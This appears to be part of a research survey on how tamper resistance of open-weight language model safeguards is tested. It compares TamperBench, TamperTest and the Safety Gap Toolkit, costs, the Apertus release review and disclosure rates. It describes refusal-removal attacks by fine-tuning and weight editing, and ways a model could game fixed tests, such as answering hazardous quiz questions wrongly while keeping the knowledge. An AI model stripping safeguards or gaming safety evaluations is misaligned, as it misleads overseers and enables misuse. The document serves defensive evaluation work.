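Testing more attacks can lower the minimum resistance measured for a safeguard but never raise it, so outside tests have tended to weaken the claims made for safeguards, even when the inventors worked carefully. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 attacks, far more than most, and still overestimated how long TAR would withstand attack.

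A safeguard's failure in testing is more informative than its success. If one team removes a safeguard within a stated budget and the model stays useful, then the safeguard can fail within that budget, whatever later tests find. If the safeguard survives, the result covers only the attacks tried, on that model, with that much effort. Tamirisa and colleagues can reasonably claim that the corrected version of TAR consistently withstood nearly all their fine-tuning attacks for 500 steps, but not that an attacker would need at least 500 steps.

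A narrow claim can still help a developer compare two safeguards under the same attacks, or show that a new one stops the most common attacks. Qi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on current safeguards, but accept that durable ones could make attacks harder. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise say that attackers can eventually bypass such safeguards and that the safeguards should only supplement other measures.

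The wording of a tamper-resistance claim matters most when a developer uses a test to defend a release. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that resistant safeguards could help developers meet their legal duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable misuse. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care against the direct removal of refusals, which is already common.

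## Why results from different tampering tests cannot be compared

If two developers each report accurately that their safeguards survived 500 steps of fine-tuning, a reader still can't tell which model is harder to tamper with, because one developer may have fine-tuned on far more harmful material or used a looser definition of failure. Casper and colleagues say the field's patchwork of evaluations is difficult to compare and trust.

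Three groups have built shared toolkits to deal with this. Hossain and colleagues made TamperBench, Dombrowski and colleagues made the Safety Gap Toolkit, and Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) made *TamperTest*, which follows a model throughout an attack. Each toolkit tests all its models the same way, so users can compare models within a toolkit. But results differ between toolkits, most clearly for TAR, the safeguard that Tamirisa and colleagues trained against simulated attackers. TAR lowers the worst-case harm score in TamperBench but ranks last in TamperTest.

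### What varies between tests

The table shows how researchers tested four kinds of safeguard, along with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which measured capability rather than resistance.

| Test | Modification | Budget | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, on TAR | Fine-tuning | Usually 1,000 steps, sometimes 5,000 | Accuracy on hazardous biology, averaged over attacks |
| Che and colleagues, on unlearning | Fine-tuning, pruning, changes to activations | Up to 50 steps of fine-tuning | Accuracy on hazardous biology after the best attack |
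| O'Brien and colleagues, on filtered data | Fine-tuning | Up to 10,000 steps | Knowledge of hazardous biology |
| Kuo and colleagues, on SEAM | Direct edit of the weights | Nearly 100 variations, no training | Share of harmful requests answered after any variation |
| Wallace and colleagues, on gpt-oss | Fine-tuning | Computing worth millions of dollars | Scores on biology and hacking tests |

No single unit of budget suits every test. Two tests that both count steps may still have very different budgets, because a step on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 70 times as much computing as a step on a 1-billion-parameter model with the same text. A direct edit takes no training steps. Money could measure every kind of attack, but the price of computing changes from year to year. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as possible units, and say that the choice remains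 unsettled in existing toolkits.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count failed attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 40 attempts of 100 steps each and only the last one works. One evaluator could report a budget of 100 steps and another could report 4,000 for the same attack.

The choice of training examples also affects the result, and a step count doesn't capture it. Casper and colleagues cite many studies in which the content of the examples strongly affected whether harmful fine-tuning worked. When Hossain and colleagues tried a much larger set of harmful examples on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best harm score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with a similar loss of general ability.

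Some measures of harm test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, and others test whether it complies with harmful requests. An ordinary model with refusal training does badly on knowledge tests even before anyone attacks it, because quiz questions about biology look harmless and it answers them. Compliance tests give a bad score to a model that never refuses, even if it has no hazardous biology knowledge and its answers would be useless to an attacker.

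Measures of general ability also give different results. Hossain and colleagues compared several of them on 16 tampered copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Changes in scores on a broad knowledge and reasoning exam correlated strongly with changes in programming and instruction following, but only weakly with changes in competition mathematics. An evaluator who used the mathematics test could therefore rule out an attack that an evaluator who used the exam would accept.

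### How the stopping point changes the ranking

Which of two models appears more resistant to tampering can depend on when the evaluator stops fine-tuning. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes two models and measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A's score stays at 0.1 until step 200 and then jumps to 0.9. Model B's score rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 over the first 50 steps and stays there.

| Evaluator stops at | A, final score | B, final score | A, average | B, average |
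|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Step 300 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Step 500 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Going by the final score, A looks safer at step 100 and B looks safer at step 500. Averaging over the run softens the jump but doesn't remove the problem. If the run stops at some step *T* after step 200, the averages are

A: (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (*T* − 200)) ÷ *T*

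B: (0.25 × 50 + 0.4 × (*T* − 50)) ÷ *T*

A and B are equally safe on average at *T* = 305. An evaluator who stops earlier will rank A as safer, and one who stops later will rank B as safer. At step 300, the average still slightly favours A, but the final score clearly favours B.

The evaluator also needs to know what score makes a model dangerous. If a score of 0.4 is enough to help someone do damage, B failed by step 50 and A lasted four times as long. If only scores above 0.5 matter, B never failed. Readers with the full set of scores can apply their own limit, but most published results give only the scores before and after the attack.

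### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of the same Llama model with different defences added. They attacked each model in nine ways. Three attacks fine-tuned the model openly on harmful examples, three hid harmful examples among harmless ones, and two used only harmless text, to imitate accidental tampering. The ninth altered the model's internal values while it was running.

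For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, the procedure is as follows.

1. Measure the original model's harmfulness and general ability.
2. Let a search program pick the settings for the attack, modify a copy of the model and measure both again.
3. Repeat until there are 40 trials, with the program using earlier results to pick later settings.
4. Discard every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its general ability.
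5. Keep the most harmful of the remaining trials.

The researchers then summarise each model by its worst case, which is the highest harm score any attack reached, and by its average score across only the malicious attacks. The average is a rough guide to how much searching an attacker might have to do before finding one that works.

The search corrects a common weakness of earlier comparisons, in which a defence might look strong because the evaluator had picked poor settings for the attack. But the search wasn't equally thorough for all nine attacks. The attack on internal values needed so much compute that it got one attempt per model instead of 40. It raised harm only mildly on the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, perhaps partly because its settings weren't searched.

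The search program also selects settings only for harm, and the researchers apply the limit on lost ability afterwards. Many of its 40 trials can therefore go to settings that ruin the model's abilities. A search that optimized for both harm and ability might find worse cases than Hossain and colleagues report.

Even this search pushed every model's worst-case score above 0.74 in one version of the paper and above 0.68 in another, so the reported figures differ within a single team's work on a single toolkit.

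### What happens when the limit moves

TamperBench needs some limit on how much general ability a model can lose in an attack. Without that limit, one of the defended Llama models went from 40% correct on the general exam to 0% after full fine-tuning, yet it still scored as dangerous on the harm measure.

The right limit is much harder to choose. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%, harm scores rose sharply for several models, including three Qwen models and a Llama model with the Triplet defence. An attacker who starts with a very capable model may accept losing 15% of its ability, in which case the 10% limit makes some models look safer than they are.

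The limit is also hard to apply accurately. To save computing time, the researchers measured general ability on only 140 questions. A model that gets 44% of them right has about 62 correct answers, so a 10% loss is about six questions. A few lucky or unlucky answers can decide whether a modification passes. The search then picks the most harmful of the trials that passed, which favours trials with lucky scores on either test.

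### Why the verdict on the defences changed

TamperBench named Triplet as a leading defence in its first version. Triplet trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. TamperBench now concludes in its abstract that current defences of this type largely fail to withstand a search over attacks.

Triplet appears effective when its results are averaged across attacks, but not when they are judged by the worst case. In the version of the paper that puts the lowest worst-case score at 0.68, Triplet reduced the average score under malicious attacks by 0.25, from 0.77 to 0.52, and the model kept most of its general ability. It reduced the worst-case score by only 0.01. An attacker who picked one attack at random would probably have more trouble with Triplet than with the undefended model, but one who tried every attack would end up with a model about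 as harmful.

The later conclusion is right for malicious tampering because the attacker chooses the attack. The average still gives some information about effort, but it depends on which attacks the evaluators included. If they added three weak attacks to the seven malicious ones, every model's average would fall without any model becoming safer. Adding attacks can only raise a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so that score at least has a consistent meaning.

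### Two scorers, two rankings

Hossain and colleagues calculated TamperBench's harm score in two ways. In one, an AI model judged each answer using a marking scheme. In the other, they used a smaller model trained to reproduce the judge's overall scores. The table gives the average score under malicious attacks for three 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model | AI judge | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
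| Llama 3, before final training | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, finished | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, finished | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The judge's scores place the Qwen model between the two Llama models in resistance to tampering, close to both. The trained scorer's results make it the most resistant of the three by a wide margin. Results from both scorers still support the paper's broader findings, such as the benefit of added defences on average, but a buyer choosing between these three models would get different rankings from the two scorers.

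The choice of harmful requests seems to matter less. On the 16 tampered Qwen models, changes in the harm score closely followed changes on a second benchmark with its own requests and scoring. Hossain and colleagues take this as support for their measure. But both benchmarks test compliance, so their agreement doesn't show whether either would match a test of dangerous knowledge.

The harm score combines refusal with the quality of the answer, so a lower score can reflect worse answers rather than better resistance to tampering. The smallest unfinished Qwen model had a lower average harm score than the 8-billion-parameter one, 0.69 against 0.83, because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. The two models refused at about the same rate.

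### TamperTest and the average over a run

Dahlgren and Muhamed object to tests that measure a model only before and after an attack. They argue a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. TamperTest therefore measures the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack.

At each step *t*, it combines two quantities. Safety, *S*(*t*), is the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, *C*(*t*), is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their product is the tamper resistance score. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under that score from the start of the attack to its last step, *T*:

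TRI = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*

Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but completely useless for the first half of a run, then perfectly useful but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. But its TRI is 0, because either safety or capability is 0 at every step.

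The formula doesn't quite match the published numbers. Over 500 steps, a model with a constant score of 0.3 would have a TRI of 150. Dahlgren and Muhamed report values from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must have divided by the length of the run. The reported TRI is therefore an average over the run, and its value depends on where the run stops, as in the example of models A and B.

The TRI averages over the course of fine-tuning, but an attacker can save a copy of the model at its most harmful point and ignore later changes. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models often became more harmful and then partly recovered during fine-tuning, and a recovery raises the TRI. The TRI also averages over four kinds of fine-tuning, so three weaker attacks can mask one very successful one.

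Multiplying safety by capability can also give very different models the same score. A hypothetical model with a safety score of 0.9 and a capability score of 0.4 gets 0.36, and so does one with a safety score of 0.4 and a capability score of 0.9. The first has little knowledge of any subject, while the second is highly capable and answers most of the hazardous questions correctly, so the two would require very different decisions.

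The TRI also includes the model's score before the attack. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, ranked first of the 11 models with 0.358. Its score may have started high and stayed there, or started higher and fallen, and readers cannot tell which from the TRI alone. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that the model's carefully made training data may explain the result, but they did not test this. The explanation would fit what O'Brien and colleagues found about filtering.

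### How much the TamperTest ranking can support

Four of the 11 models are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, three of them with an added defence.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that the model trained this way outperforms the undefended one. The difference is only 0.005, and some or all of it may come from differences between Llama 3, which the defended models are based on, and Llama 3.1, which the undefended model is based on.

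When the researchers changed one training setting in their attacks on Llama 3.1, its TRI fell from 0.314 to 0.292. The drop is small compared with the range across all 11 models, and they reasonably conclude that the overall ranking is stable. The best models also did well under all four kinds of attack. But the drop of 0.022 is more than four times the lead that the model with latent adversarial training has over the undefended model, and would be enough to push Llama 3.1 below the version with representation rerouting. Each test also has only 100 questions, so chance alone could easily change an accuracy score by a few points.

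A change of that size would not, however, lift TAR out of last place. The paper lists TAR at 0.161 in its text and 0.145 in its table, but TAR ranks last either way.

### Why TAR does well on one test and badly on another

In TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.21, while Triplet lowered it by 0.01. These results differ from TamperTest's mainly because the two toolkits differ in how they treat ability that the defence itself has destroyed.

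TAR lowered the Llama model's score on TamperBench's general exam from 44% to about 16% before any attack. TamperBench measures an attack's damage relative to the model the attacker starts with, so its harm score leaves out this earlier loss. TamperTest multiplies safety by the model's actual capability, so the loss lowers TAR's score at every step.

TamperBench's limit may even help TAR. The model's 16% score is about 22 of the 140 questions, so a 10% loss is about two questions. An attack that lowers the score by three questions does not count, even if it makes the model harmful. An attack on the undefended model could lower the score by twice as many questions and still count.

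TamperTest gave TAR an average safety score of 0.917, which means that the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give an answer the software could recognise, and TamperTest counted every such failure as safe behaviour.

Hossain and colleagues found the same fault on their exam. The TAR model failed to give an answer letter 22% of the time, although the instructions asked for one. When they had an AI model judge the content of its answers instead, its score rose from 16% to 24%, still far below the 40% or more scored by the other defended models. TAR had damaged the model, but part of the apparent damage was a failure to follow the required format.

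A deployer who wants a useful model would learn more from TamperTest's result, which shows how much ability the model loses because of the defence. TamperBench's result is more informative for a developer who wants to know how harmful an attacker could make the model. Neither result shows whether more training could restore both the dangerous knowledge and the lost ability.

### Measuring what the safeguards were hiding

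The Safety Gap Toolkit instead estimates how much danger a model's safeguards conceal, based on the model's compliance and accuracy. It measures compliance on 1,111 open-ended harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and accuracy on a separate set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related subjects.

The toolkit also avoids the formatting problem. It takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, rather than requiring the model to write one, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused or rambled. The TAR model might therefore get a quite different score on hazardous biology with the toolkit than in TamperTest, even though its knowledge is the same.

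Dombrowski and colleagues compared models from two families, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widens as models grow. Larger models contain more knowledge that an attacker can use once the refusals are removed. The other two toolkits cannot show this trend because the models in their main experiments stop at 8 billion parameters. *TamperTest* finds no relationship between size and resistance. This doesn't contradict the Safety Gap result, because *TamperTest* measures how well a model resists tampering, while the Safety Gap toolkit measures how much capability is exposed when the safeguards are removed.

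For a release decision, a model's dangerous capability after tampering matters more than the gap between its capability before and after. A model might answer 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and already comply with 95% of harmful requests when the developer releases it. Its dangerous capability would be 0.76 before tampering and about the same afterwards, so its gap would be close to 0. A carefully safeguarded model with the same knowledge might have a gap of 0.7. The first release is at least as dangerous as the second, but a reader who saw only the gaps might conclude the opposite.

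The toolkit also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. Dombrowski and colleagues included two ways of removing safeguards, fine-tuning and directly editing the weights, and they report the state of the model afterwards. A safeguard that fails after ten fine-tuning steps could leave the same gap as one that fails after a thousand.

### What none of the toolkits covers

The differences between the three come down to a few choices.

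| | TamperBench | TamperTest | Safety Gap Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Eight kinds of fine-tuning, one change to internal values | Four kinds of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and direct edits |
| Harm | Compliance and quality of the answer | Knowledge of hazardous biology | Compliance × knowledge |
| General ability | Limit on how much an attack may cost | Part of the score | Separate rating of ordinary answers |
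| Main result | Worst case, and average over attacks | Average over the run | Rise after removal of safeguards |
| Largest model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 405 billion |

Even the Safety Gap Toolkit can only modify models that fit on one server, which means up to about 300 billion parameters with eight high-end chips. It also doesn't support fine-tuning or editing quantised models, which many people run because they need less hardware.

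TamperBench covers only defences that make a model refuse, and it is poorly suited to safeguards that rely on the model lacking harmful knowledge. Its harm score rewards answers that are specific and convincing, whether or not they are correct. A model trained on data filtered to remove that knowledge could stop refusing, confidently invent a procedure and score as harmful as a model that knows a real one. TamperBench would need a test of knowledge to compare the two fairly. TamperTest has such a test for biology, but none of its 11 models comes from the research on filtering.

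All three toolkits concentrate on a few types of modification. None tests whether merging, pruning, quantisation or distillation (training a second model on the first one's output) weakens a safeguard. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied such changes as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering. A top score in any of the toolkits is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards will survive if it is merged with another model or compressed for a phone.

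Casper and colleagues criticise two earlier frameworks, those of Hossain and Dombrowski, for leaving several of these problems open. These include the lack of an agreed unit of budget and the sensitivity of results to small changes in settings and to how an evaluator draws out a model's abilities. TamperBench's search partly addresses the sensitivity to settings. The newer TamperTest addresses the stopping point, but it produces a number that is hard to interpret.

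### One standard, and how developers could train to pass it

The best argument for a common standard is that developers can currently choose the measure that suits them. Triplet's developers could truthfully quote its average in TamperBench and leave out its worst case, while TAR's developers could quote its worst case there and leave out its place in TamperTest. A shared test would make such choices visible and let a regulator or deployer compare two models without first working out how each developer had tested its own.

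Developers could still pass a fixed common test with superficial safeguards. All three toolkits publish their attacks, so a developer can train a model to withstand exactly those. Casper and colleagues note that existing defences already tend to be trained against a narrow class of attacks, and independent re-tests have shown that such resistance can carry over poorly to other attacks, or even to the same attack with its examples reordered.

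Each measure also has a weakness that a developer could exploit, perhaps unintentionally. TamperTest's safety score would rise if a model learned to give wrong answers to multiple-choice biology questions while keeping the knowledge. A model that loses its abilities whenever it is fine-tuned would score very well on TamperBench, because the limit on lost ability would disqualify the successful attacks. SEAM works roughly this way, although it often gave little protection against a direct edit. Rescaling a model's weights, as Rosati and colleagues describe, could improve its result on any test with a fixed number of steps.

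Evaluators could keep some attacks secret and change them from time to time. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar for Che and colleagues when its staff used a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Secret attacks are harder to train against, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator's account of how strong they were. Evaluators could also publish one set of attacks and keep a smaller set private, which would give developers attacks to test against and still catch those who had prepared only for the public set.

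A reporting standard would be easier to agree on than a standard attack, and harder to game. Evaluators could state the class of attack, give the budget in steps, tokens and compute, and include failed attempts. They could publish separate scores for compliance, knowledge and general ability at several points during the attack, so that readers could apply their own limits and stopping points. Evaluators already have most of these numbers by the time they calculate a summary score. Dahlgren and Muhamed, for instance, print separate curves for safety and capability in an appendix, which are more informative than the TRI.

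The attacks will have to keep changing, and both TamperBench and TamperTest let other researchers add new ones. Each addition makes old results harder to compare with new results, since a model tested against nine attacks in 2026 had an easier test than one tested against 20 in 2028. Evaluators therefore need to report the toolkit version with each score, and someone has to retest the older models that people still use.

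## What the tests cost and whether developers can afford them

Retesting old models against every new attack takes computing time and skilled staff, and the evaluator pays for most of this. Someone who only wants to show that a safeguard fails needs one successful attack, which Casper and colleagues think may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An evaluator who wants to know the worst that attackers could do has to keep testing after a success, because another method might do more damage, and after a failure, because different settings might work.

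Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive" because even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in several ways at once. They add that nobody yet knows which variations an evaluator needs to run.

### The size of a broad search

TamperBench covers 21 models, nine attacks and up to 40 trials for each pair, which gives an upper limit of

21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 modification runs

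Hossain and colleagues ran fewer in their main experiment, because one run of the attack on internal values costs seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. They tried that attack once per model, so the total was nearer to

21 × 8 × 40 + 21 = 6,741

A full search with the ninth attack would have taken 840 runs and as much compute as about 6,300 fine-tuning runs, nearly doubling the total. The researchers also applied seven defences separately to each of three models and tested the 21 resulting models the same way, which probably doubled the number of runs. They ran only 90 trials in all on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

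They then had to test what each run produced. The latest version of the paper uses 560 exam questions to measure general ability, compared with 140 in another version. Over 6,741 runs, that comes to about 3.8 million answers, not including the tests for harm.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, let the researchers use its computing cluster, and the company Equistamp helped them program several of the defences and evaluations.

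A developer needs only the part of the search that concerns its own model, which is 320 fine-tuning runs and one run of the compute-heavy attack. Together these take about as much computing as 328 fine-tuning runs. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI agents, values an hour on one A100, a common data-centre chip, at $4. The table's rough estimate uses that price and assumes that modifying and testing an 8-billion-parameter model takes either one or ten chip-hours, and that the cost rises in proportion to the model's size.

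| Model size | At one chip-hour per run (8-billion model) | At ten chip-hours per run (8-billion model) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| 70 billion | $11,500 | $115,000 |
| 405 billion | $66,000 | $660,000 |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and the difficulty of splitting a very large model across many chips. Failed and preliminary runs alone can cost a lot. The main comparison in *MAS-Guard* cost about $14,000, but the whole project, including development and side experiments, cost about $80,000.

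### Graders and auditors

Testing a modified model can cost more than modifying it. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines whether models really improve when they train on their own output, illustrates this with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took about 270 steps, while each of the three main audits collected about 600,000 answers by having four saved versions of the model attempt 1,163 problems 128 times each. The three audits together cost $1,465, nearly all of it for generating answers. A developer can therefore estimate much of the cost in advance from the number of questions, attempts and saved versions.

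Testing costs more when a second AI model has to judge long conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that one set of results cost about $160,000 in access to closed models. One comparison, which involved judging the same conversations repeatedly, cost $12,800.

Human experts are harder to price, and there seem to be no published figures for grading answers about hazardous biology. Suppose two biologists each grade 500 written answers, spend 15 minutes on each and charge $150 an hour. Their fees would be

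2 × 500 × 0.25 × $150 = $37,500

The rates are invented, but under these assumptions grading costs more than the entire attack search on an 8-billion-parameter model. An evaluator who wants a human baseline, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, also has to pay experts to take the tests.

Full audits cost even more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside scrutiny for leading AI companies and estimates their prices "with very high uncertainty". A lowest-level audit would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, while a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more. The top two levels, which involve continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. These audits cover a company's safety and security practices as a whole, so a tampering test would account for only part of the price.

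### Who really lacks the money

A developer that can afford to train a large model can almost certainly afford the computing for a broad attack search. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a Swiss public project. The project's latest round of training took about 225,000 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.5 million for one with 70 billion. Even at ten chip-hours per run, the search in the table would add less than 2% to either figure. The project's chips are also newer than the A100, so the search would probably take less time on them.

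The complaint about resources applies much more to university groups and small laboratories, especially those that modify other people's models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a fine-tuning study on small models, cost $88.60 in total, including setup and downloads. Even the lowest figure in the table is about 15 times that amount. A group working at that scale would probably also have no biologists or security specialists to call on. Researchers from several universities and a research nonprofit wrote TamperBench, and even they relied on someone else's computers.

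Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba could have paid for tampering tests, so lack of money does not explain why they mention none in the model reports that Casper and colleagues surveyed. Some of these companies may have run tests without reporting them, or thought their models too weak to need any. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a large company can run such a test before a release.

### Why a company with money might not test

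Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for their most capable open-weight models, partly because any safeguard can withstand only limited tampering. Developers also gain little from testing those safeguards. A developer that tests its model's refusals will probably learn that they are easy to remove, as they are in other models. If it publishes the result, it invites criticism, and if the model also proves dangerous, it may have to cancel the release. A developer that runs no test avoids both problems for now, while the people who might be harmed bear the risk.

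The lack of an agreed method gives companies a more defensible reason to wait. Critics can say that a stronger attack exists than those a developer chose, and a competitor can get a better score by running a weaker test. This helps explain why published tests differ so much, but it doesn't adequately explain why so few exist, since a company can choose a method and describe it, as OpenAI did.

Legal exposure may also matter, though there is little direct evidence. A written finding that a model becomes dangerous after modification could help someone sue the developer later, so a company's lawyers might prefer not to have one. But a court might consider it careless not to have tested. The obstacles to outside testers are better documented. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to act against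 people who test safeguards in good faith. Some put legal or technical barriers in their way. Those developers are turning away testing that others might have done at their own expense.

Competition probably makes time scarcer than money for developers, which may be why OpenAI asked its reviewers only for quick changes. A developer that spends another month on tests gives customers a month to adopt a competitor's model. A common testing requirement would remove that disadvantage among the developers it covered, but not relative to developers in countries without one.

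These reasons matter for policy because subsidies address only the lack of money. A grant for computing time could allow a university group to run the tests, but it would do little for a company that already has the chips and sees no reason to use them for testing.

### How the Apertus team tested its release

The Apertus 1.5 project tested modified versions of its model before release, which shows that a developer outside the large companies can do so. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS lead the project, which published its report in October 2026. The project releases its weights, code and training recipes, and uses only openly available training data.

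Like OpenAI, Xu and colleagues judge what the model can do separately from what it is willing to do. In their process, a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release, whereas on ordinary benchmarks a good average can make up for a few bad results.

The team copied every version of the model it might publish and edited the copy's weights directly to remove its refusals. Staff then questioned both versions by hand about weapons, military knowledge, disinformation and child sexual abuse. With the unedited version, they played a malicious user who pretends to have innocent reasons and returns over several conversations. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has a different alphabet and many speakers in Switzerland, but much less training text.

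The project could not release a model without this review. The head of safety and security added a recommendation to the full results, and both went into the decision.

Three outside organisations had access to the models before release, including the copies without refusals. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined their usefulness for cyberattacks. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, looked at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, assessed the overall risk.

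In the weapons tests, the edited copies produced realistic-looking instructions, but none that the testers examined was enough for someone to build a weapon at home or added to what was already on the web. The edited copies gave no useful military information. They complied with requests about child sexual abuse no more readily than similar edited models already available to download. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for attacks and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The team concluded that none of these findings should block the release.

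The conclusion seems reasonable for these models, but the tests had limits. Editing a model directly to remove its refusals doesn't teach it new skills, whereas OpenAI also tried to train gpt-oss in dangerous skills. The weapons test also assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. It excluded making biological weapons, which takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to get and assemble. Xu and colleagues say such tests matter for frontier models but are not a main concern for a medium-sized one.

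Outsiders also cannot easily check the review. The team keeps its criteria private because publishing them could help malicious users, and it provides the report only on request. It did not finish one planned benchmark, on how people interact with AI, in time.

The team's approach depends on the models staying fairly weak. The released 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of harmful requests that used human-written prompts designed to get round refusals. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability. If a later Apertus model is much more capable, the same review could have a very different result.

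The Apertus case is encouraging evidence about cost, but it is unusual. Editing the weights requires no model training, so it probably added little to a project allocated 9 million chip-hours. Most of the effort must have gone into manual testing. But Apertus had a national supercomputer, and two of its three outside evaluators belong to the Swiss government. A start-up could make the same edit in an afternoon, but it could not count on a federal weapons laboratory to examine the result.

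### Ways to lower the cost

Shared tools mainly save programming work. A developer can give TamperBench a model and a list of attacks, and a single script runs the attacks and scores the results. Laboratories then don't each have to rebuild attacks that already work elsewhere. The developer still has to provide the computing time and the experts.

Testing with a small set of informative attacks would take less computing. In TamperBench, one class of fine-tuning attack did the most harm on 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who ran it first would often find the worst case early. If the aim is only to check whether refusals survive, the evaluator can stop at the first clear failure. Only a model that withstood the first few attacks would need the broad search, and few current models would withstand them. Stopping early would work less well for a worst-case capability test, because the first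 success does not show how much further a better attack could go. Developers could also train against a short public list more easily.

Automated grading is already cheap. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent questioned a fine-tuned model and looked through its training data for about $1 per audit, while the average fine-tune had cost $120. Hossain and colleagues saved money by using a simple program to read the answer letter. The program agreed with an AI judge 98.4% of the time. The important exception was the model with the TAR defence, which often left out the letter. Cheap graders therefore need spot checks, particularly on models with unusual defences. An AI agent can also tell whether a model complies with harmful requests much more easily than whether a laboratory procedure would work.

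Pooling would help most with the cost of experts. A public or jointly funded evaluator could hire biologists and security specialists once, keep a private set of questions and use them for many models. Large companies could pay a fee, and public money could cover universities and small developers, as it effectively did for Apertus. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that automation and shared spending on infrastructure could lower the price of audits over time, but warns that higher stakes may justify more computing per audit, which could cancel the saving. A pooled evaluator would also need enough staff to avoid becoming the bottleneck that opponents of compulsory testing expect.

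Matching the amount of testing to a model's capability would help small developers most. A developer could begin as the Apertus team did, by removing the model's refusals and testing its knowledge. If the edited model were far weaker than open-weight models already in circulation, the developer could reasonably stop there. If it were nearly as strong or stronger, the developer would go on to fine-tune it for dangerous skills and then bring in outside experts. The cheap first step has to catch the models that need the expensive tests, and a short quiz might miss a model that becomes much more capable with a little training. Adding a few fine-tuning runs at that stage would be sensible, and on a small model they would cost less than an hour of a biologist's time.

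## What developers disclose about tampering tests

Developers can run tampering tests without publishing the results, so published documents show only part of the testing that takes place. Casper and colleagues surveyed those documents in late 2025 and found tampering tests reported for one of ten widely used language model families, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Apertus team has since reported tests of edited copies of its models, but the technical reports for several other 2026 releases focus on what the models can do for users.

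### One family in ten

Casper and colleagues chose the ten families using Hugging Face download figures as of 15 October 2025. They took the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a foundation model (a general model that others can build on) in 2025. They then picked each organisation's most downloaded model and treated models that share a report as one family. The families were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5.

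The table shows how many model families fall at each level of disclosure for five kinds of safeguard. The level reflects how much the developer wrote about the safeguard as a safety measure in the family's technical report or model card.

| Safeguard | No mention | 1–3 sentences | Paragraph | Section or paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
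| Tampering evaluations | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staged release | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing models after release | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

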